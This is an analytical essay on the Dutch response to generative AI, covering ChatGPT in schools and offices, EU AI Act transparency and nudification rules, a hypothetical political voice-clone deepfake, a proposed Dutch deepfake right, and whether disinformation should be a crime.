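By January 2023, Dutch pupils were using ChatGPT for homework. One pupil told the magazine LINDA. that assignments often ask for answers in the pupil's own words, but that no teacher would check them. Nobody knew how many pupils cheated. Later that month, a member of parliament asked the government to investigate ChatGPT's dangers and get it out of classrooms. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2023), the lower house's record of written questions, the education ministers left the decision to schools.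 They suggested that teachers assess both the writing process and the finished text, or have pupils write in class with pen and paper.

In *ChatGPT is een extra klasgenoot*, Van Boheemen (2023) thought the worries about education were mostly unfounded. He argued that pupils from prosperous families had always had help from parents and tutors, and that ChatGPT gave everyone an extra classmate to ask. He expected its mistakes to encourage pupils to keep thinking and check other sources. He conceded that writing tests would need supervision.

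The argument about fairness is strong, but the one about mistakes depends on pupils noticing them. Levels and Schokker point out that people can only judge what they understand, so beginners are least able to spot an error. They also warn that a chatbot that answers too soon removes the mental effort pupils need to learn something deeply. A program that instead asks pupils about their assumptions can strengthen critical thinking. Researchers still do not know when in their learning pupils should start using AI, or how much time they should spend without it.

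The Sogeti team compared resistance to ChatGPT with maths teachers' protests against the calculator in 1988. In the Kohnstamm lecture, the media scholar José Van Dijck (2026) also traced the history of classroom technology from the calculator to ChatGPT, but focused on how schools come to depend on such technology. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot runs on a company's servers, and the company can change its price or its answers during the school year.

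### Are the enthusiasm and the alarm compatible?

The Sogeti report encourages companies to experiment with AI, but it also repeats some of the NRC article's gloomiest material, including the stochastic parrot, the crushed porcelain and the comparison with a calculator, which has the same mistake about why ChatGPT's answers vary. Whoever wrote the NRC article, the four people who wrote the report evidently thought its warnings were compatible with their advice to companies.

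Generative AI makes plausible text cheap to produce, which helps both a shop that needs a hundred product descriptions and a propagandist who wants to publish as many false news stories. A company also has protections that the public lacks. Its employees can check a draft letter against the customer's order, and the company has a reason to check because it loses money if the letter promises the wrong discount. An anonymous propagandist usually faces no penalty for publishing a falsehood.

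Companies can also gain individually from something that harms them collectively. In one of the Sogeti report's examples, a job applicant has ChatGPT write a polished letter, and the recipient has ChatGPT summarise it. Both save time, but the employer learns less about the applicant from the letter. Marketing could similarly fill the web with unread text. According to TechCentral.ie, 35 percent of Dutch businesses that use AI already use it for marketing or sales. A company that abstains on its own loses ground to competitors without noticeably reducing the amount of such text. Advising each company to use AI is therefore consistent with asking the government to restrict everyone's use of it.

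This defence works only if people check what the software produces. In March 2023, Gates expected developers to largely fix problems such as invented hotels and wrong sums in less than two years. Models have since become far better at mathematics, but the false quotations in Vandermeersch's newsletter date from October 2025 onwards. More reliable software can even make people less careful. Levels and Schokker cite a field experiment in which experienced recruiters performed better with inaccurate AI, which they had to check, than with accurate AI, which they followed almost blindly. An employer who buys AI to save time also has a reason to cut the time for checking, but that checking was supposed to make AI safer in an office than on the open internet.

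## What regulation was called for, and what does the law now require?

The NRC article of December 2022 ends with a demand that the use of ChatGPT "must be restricted and, in case of abuse, even punishable". It doesn't specify whose use, so the government could meet the demand by keeping ChatGPT away from children, making companies apply for a licence or ordering OpenAI to refuse certain requests. The article doesn't define abuse either. A foreign government that spreads invented news would surely count, but a pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay might not. Pepping's English version also doesn't name a regulator or court to enforce the rule.

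The reasoning behind the demand supports a broad restriction. According to the article, ChatGPT is not a neutral tool, and even its most positive uses will change what people consider real. If those uses also do damage, punishing abusers is not enough. Van der Sloot and colleagues made a similar argument about deepfakes in a 2021 study for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. They thought the technology inherently confused fact and fiction, so even good uses had a harmful side effect. Their twelve options for lawmakers included a ban on making, offering, downloading or using deepfake software, though they left it to politicians to decide whether that was desirable.

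A later Dutch proposal is much more precise about who would be restricted, who would decide on exceptions and by what test. *GenAI aan rechtenfaculteiten uit voorzorg verbieden* ("Ban GenAI at law faculties as a precaution"), from 2025, would prohibit generative AI at law faculties unless a joint committee of the faculties finds a particular use demonstrably valuable and responsible. This would also be easier to carry out than a restriction on the general public, because faculties already set rules for their students and can make them write under supervision.

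Searches found no dated statement by Duivestein on the EU AI Act, labelling, a pause in AI development or the duties of platforms, so it is not known whether he shared the NRC article's demand. In April 2023 he advised readers to distrust everything online by default, which requires no new law.

### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act mostly regulates companies and other organisations. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from *deployers*, who use them professionally. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers. The Act therefore does not generally restrict the public's use of chatbots, as the NRC article seems to have called for.

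Instead, Article 50 requires openness about AI. Four of its rules bear on chatbots and synthetic media:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a form that software can read | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
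| Disclose that an image, recording or video is a deepfake | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose that AI wrote or altered a text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The later date for marking comes from an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The other duties in Article 50 had no such grace period, according to the law firm Freshfields. The amendment also postponed the rules for many "high-risk" systems, including AI used in employment and education, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake this for a general pause. A company that breaks the rules of Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

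A machine-readable mark can be a label stored in the file or a watermark, a faint pattern in the sound or pixels that software can detect. It lets a search engine, for example, recognise synthetic media even when a person notices nothing. Disclosing a deepfake, by contrast, means telling the audience. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic imitations of existing objects, places and events as well as people. *Heads up! AI Act transparency obligations now in effect*, by the Dutch consultancy ICTRecht, says organisations often underestimate how much of their marketing material needs a label. Makers of satire and art must still disclose deepfakes but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

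The Act makes a larger exception for text. A deployer doesn't have to disclose AI's role if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that has checked an article can therefore print it without telling readers that a chatbot drafted it.

The exception rests on the idea that readers can hold a publisher to account, but it does not guarantee a careful check. An editor who reads a chatbot's draft and misses an invented quotation, as happened with Vandermeersch's newsletter, could still argue that a human had reviewed the text and publish it without a label. Article 50 does not require chatbot output to be true, so it does little about hallucinations, one of the NRC article's main complaints.

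### The ban on "nudification" apps

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or sound of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The new provisions, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), forbid placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

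The Act applies to general image generators as well as dedicated "undressing" apps. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not offer an AI system in the EU without adequate technical safeguards against making this material, such as software that detects abuse. This requirement is the part of the Act closest to what the NRC article demanded. The Act also defines the abuse, lists forbidden acts and sets a penalty, none of which the article did.

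Dutch law already covered some of these cases. In 2023 an Amsterdam court found that making and spreading a fake nude image of someone was a crime. At the end of March 2026, eight months before the EU ban, a Dutch judge banned the "undress" feature of Grok, the AI app of the social media platform X, according to *Deepfakes: what can you do about them?*, a law firm's guide. The EU ban also requires providers to prevent such images in advance, without waiting for a victim or campaign group to sue.

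### A politician's cloned voice before an election

Most political deepfakes are not sexual, and the rules for these are less direct. Suppose a recording spreads on a large social media platform three days before a Dutch election. In it, a party leader appears to promise a donor lower taxes. A paid campaign worker for a rival party made it with a commercial voice-cloning program.

Article 50 requires the program's maker to mark the recording as synthetic in machine-readable form, but it does not require the maker to refuse to clone a politician's voice. The campaign worker can play the recording aloud and record it again, which removes any label stored in the file and may damage a watermark. Seeman (2025), in *Deepfakes – can the AI Act protect Europe?*, reports that experts at a lawyers' conference considered watermarks easy to remove.

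The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk", and a code of practice includes false content among the risks their providers must limit. Hugenholtz (2026), in *Een naburig deepfake-recht. Echt?*, has no doubt that apps for making deepfakes of people fall under these rules. That seems too broad, because the rules apply only to the most capable or influential general-purpose models, and a specialised voice program may not be one.

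The campaign worker uses the program professionally and so has to disclose that the recording is a deepfake. Anyone who wants to deceive voters will ignore this duty, and a private citizen who made the same recording for fun might not have it at all. But other laws apply to both of them:

- **Privacy law.** A recording of a voice is personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Someone who shares a clone on social media soon leaves the private sphere that the GDPR exempts, and then needs the politician's consent or an interest that outweighs the politician's. Satire may pass that test, but a forged promise to a donor almost certainly would not.
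- **Civil law.** The politician can go to court over damage to reputation. Dutch *portrait right*, which lets people object to the publication of their image, is no help, because a Dutch court ruled in 2020 that a sound recording is not a portrait. Timmermans could in principle have invoked it against the fake pictures of his arrest.
- **Criminal law.** Using a deepfake is not directly punishable in itself, as the law firm Hoogenraad & Haak notes in *Deepfakes: the legal risks*. Prosecutors would need another offence, such as defamation.

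In 2021, van der Sloot and colleagues found a gap in the criminal code's rules on identity fraud. One article punishes the misuse of biometric data, such as a voice or fingerprint, when the data serve to identify someone. Another article covers identity fraud with other kinds of data. A voice clone used to fool voters, rather than to pass a bank's voice check, could be covered by neither. The researchers suggested closing the gap by deleting a few words.

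Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the platform does not have to search for illegal recordings, but once someone has notified it of one, it must remove the recording promptly or risk liability. Siegel and Klos stress in *Straffe desinformatiewetgeving?* (2024) that disinformation is not illegal as such. If the recording breaks no law, the platform may leave it online, make it less visible or add context, in line with its own terms of use.

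Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose to democratic processes. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover if they fail. The DSA lists marking deepfakes among the measures these platforms may take, so Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes* slightly overstates the law when it describes marking as a requirement.

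The politician therefore has plenty of legal options but only three days to use them. The platform can act fastest, but it first has to work out whether the recording is fake, and the campaign worker has a reason to insist that it is real.

### Should everyone own their deepfakes?

On 30 October 2025, the day after the parliamentary election, a Dutch bill on deepfakes became public. Rosemarijn Dral, a member of parliament for the liberal-conservative VVD, had drafted it but lost her seat in the election. The bill still went to public consultation, and most responses were critical. The coalition agreement of January 2026 has a few sentences on deepfakes but does not mention the bill.

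The bill would give everyone a *neighbouring right*, a right related to copyright like the one musicians have in their performances. Nobody could make, copy, sell or publish a deepfake of a person's image or voice without permission. The right would last until seventy years after the person's death, and people could license it in writing.

Under present law, a judge often has to weigh the victim's privacy against the maker's freedom of expression. Dirk Visser, a Leiden law professor who worked on the bill with members of parliament, argues that an absolute right would remove this uncertainty because the maker would always need permission (*Danish citizens to get copyright to their whole body*, Leiden University, 2025). According to the bill's explanatory notes, citizens also find the existing rules unclear, scattered and hard to know about.

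Bernt Hugenholtz, emeritus professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the bill uses the wrong legal framework. Copyright and related rights exist to encourage people to create things and sell them. He argues that applying such a right to deepfakes would create a market in them and make them more normal. The bill's explanatory notes mention the digital shows of ABBA and Kiss as examples of commercial opportunity. Hugenholtz fears that technology companies could buy licences from ordinary people and later sell deepfakes of the dead back to their families.

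He also finds technical faults in the bill. It covers only material that someone could mistake for real, so a fake sex video of a celebrity might fall outside it if viewers found the scene too unlikely to be real. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent at any time, and the bill leaves unclear what would then happen to a licence they had signed. Damages in copyright cases usually depend on the licence fee the owner lost, which is a poor measure of the harm to a victim who would never have sold a licence.

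The objection about damages is especially strong because it concerns the people who most need protection. But Hugenholtz is too quick to dismiss the complaint about clarity. His own survey of the existing remedies covers portrait right, data protection, tort and a long list of crimes, and few victims could work out which ones to use without a lawyer. Parliament could make the rules clearer without creating a tradable right, for instance by extending portrait right to voices.

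Four years before the bill, Van der Sloot and colleagues found that existing law already prohibited or limited most harmful uses of deepfakes. They identified a few gaps but concluded that the main problem was enforcement. In *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* (2026), Hugenholtz uses their finding to argue against both bills, since a new right is no easier to enforce against an anonymous person in an unknown country.

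### Should disinformation be a crime?

The NRC article called for punishment, but neither Article 50 nor the Dutch bill would punish most people who spread falsehoods. Several EU countries, including Hungary, Greece and Romania, have broad laws that make spreading disinformation a crime. Siegel and Klos advise the Netherlands against such a law because disinformation is hard to define, and a law that limits speech must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids.

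The EU's 2018 code of practice for platforms mostly reserved the term *disinformation* for deliberate deception, but its 2022 successor also applies it to false information that people share in good faith. A loose definition does limited harm when a platform uses it to decide where to add a warning, but in criminal law it could turn an honest mistake into an offence. France has several laws against disinformation, but Siegel and Klos found that judges there have a very limited role because of concern for free expression.

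A Dutch criminal law would also require platforms to remove disinformation once a user had properly reported it, because the DSA counts anything that breaks a valid national law as illegal content. A politician caught on a genuine recording could then report it as a fake, and a cautious platform might take it down. In that case, the law would strengthen the liar's dividend, which the NRC article presented as a greater danger than the lies themselves.

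Those who want tougher measures can reply that existing remedies are slow and expensive. Victims usually have to go to the police or pay for a civil case themselves, while copies of the deepfake keep spreading. In July 2025, four members of parliament from different parties (Van der Werf, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) asked the government about a complaint from the foundation Stop Online Shaming. The foundation had said that the police, the prosecution service and the data protection authority apparently lacked the capacity to act and did not make it a priority.

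That complaint is a good argument for more investigators and quicker procedures, but a weaker one for a new offence. Making disinformation a crime would save victims some legal costs because the police and prosecutors would pursue the cases. But according to the foundation, they are already failing to enforce existing laws.
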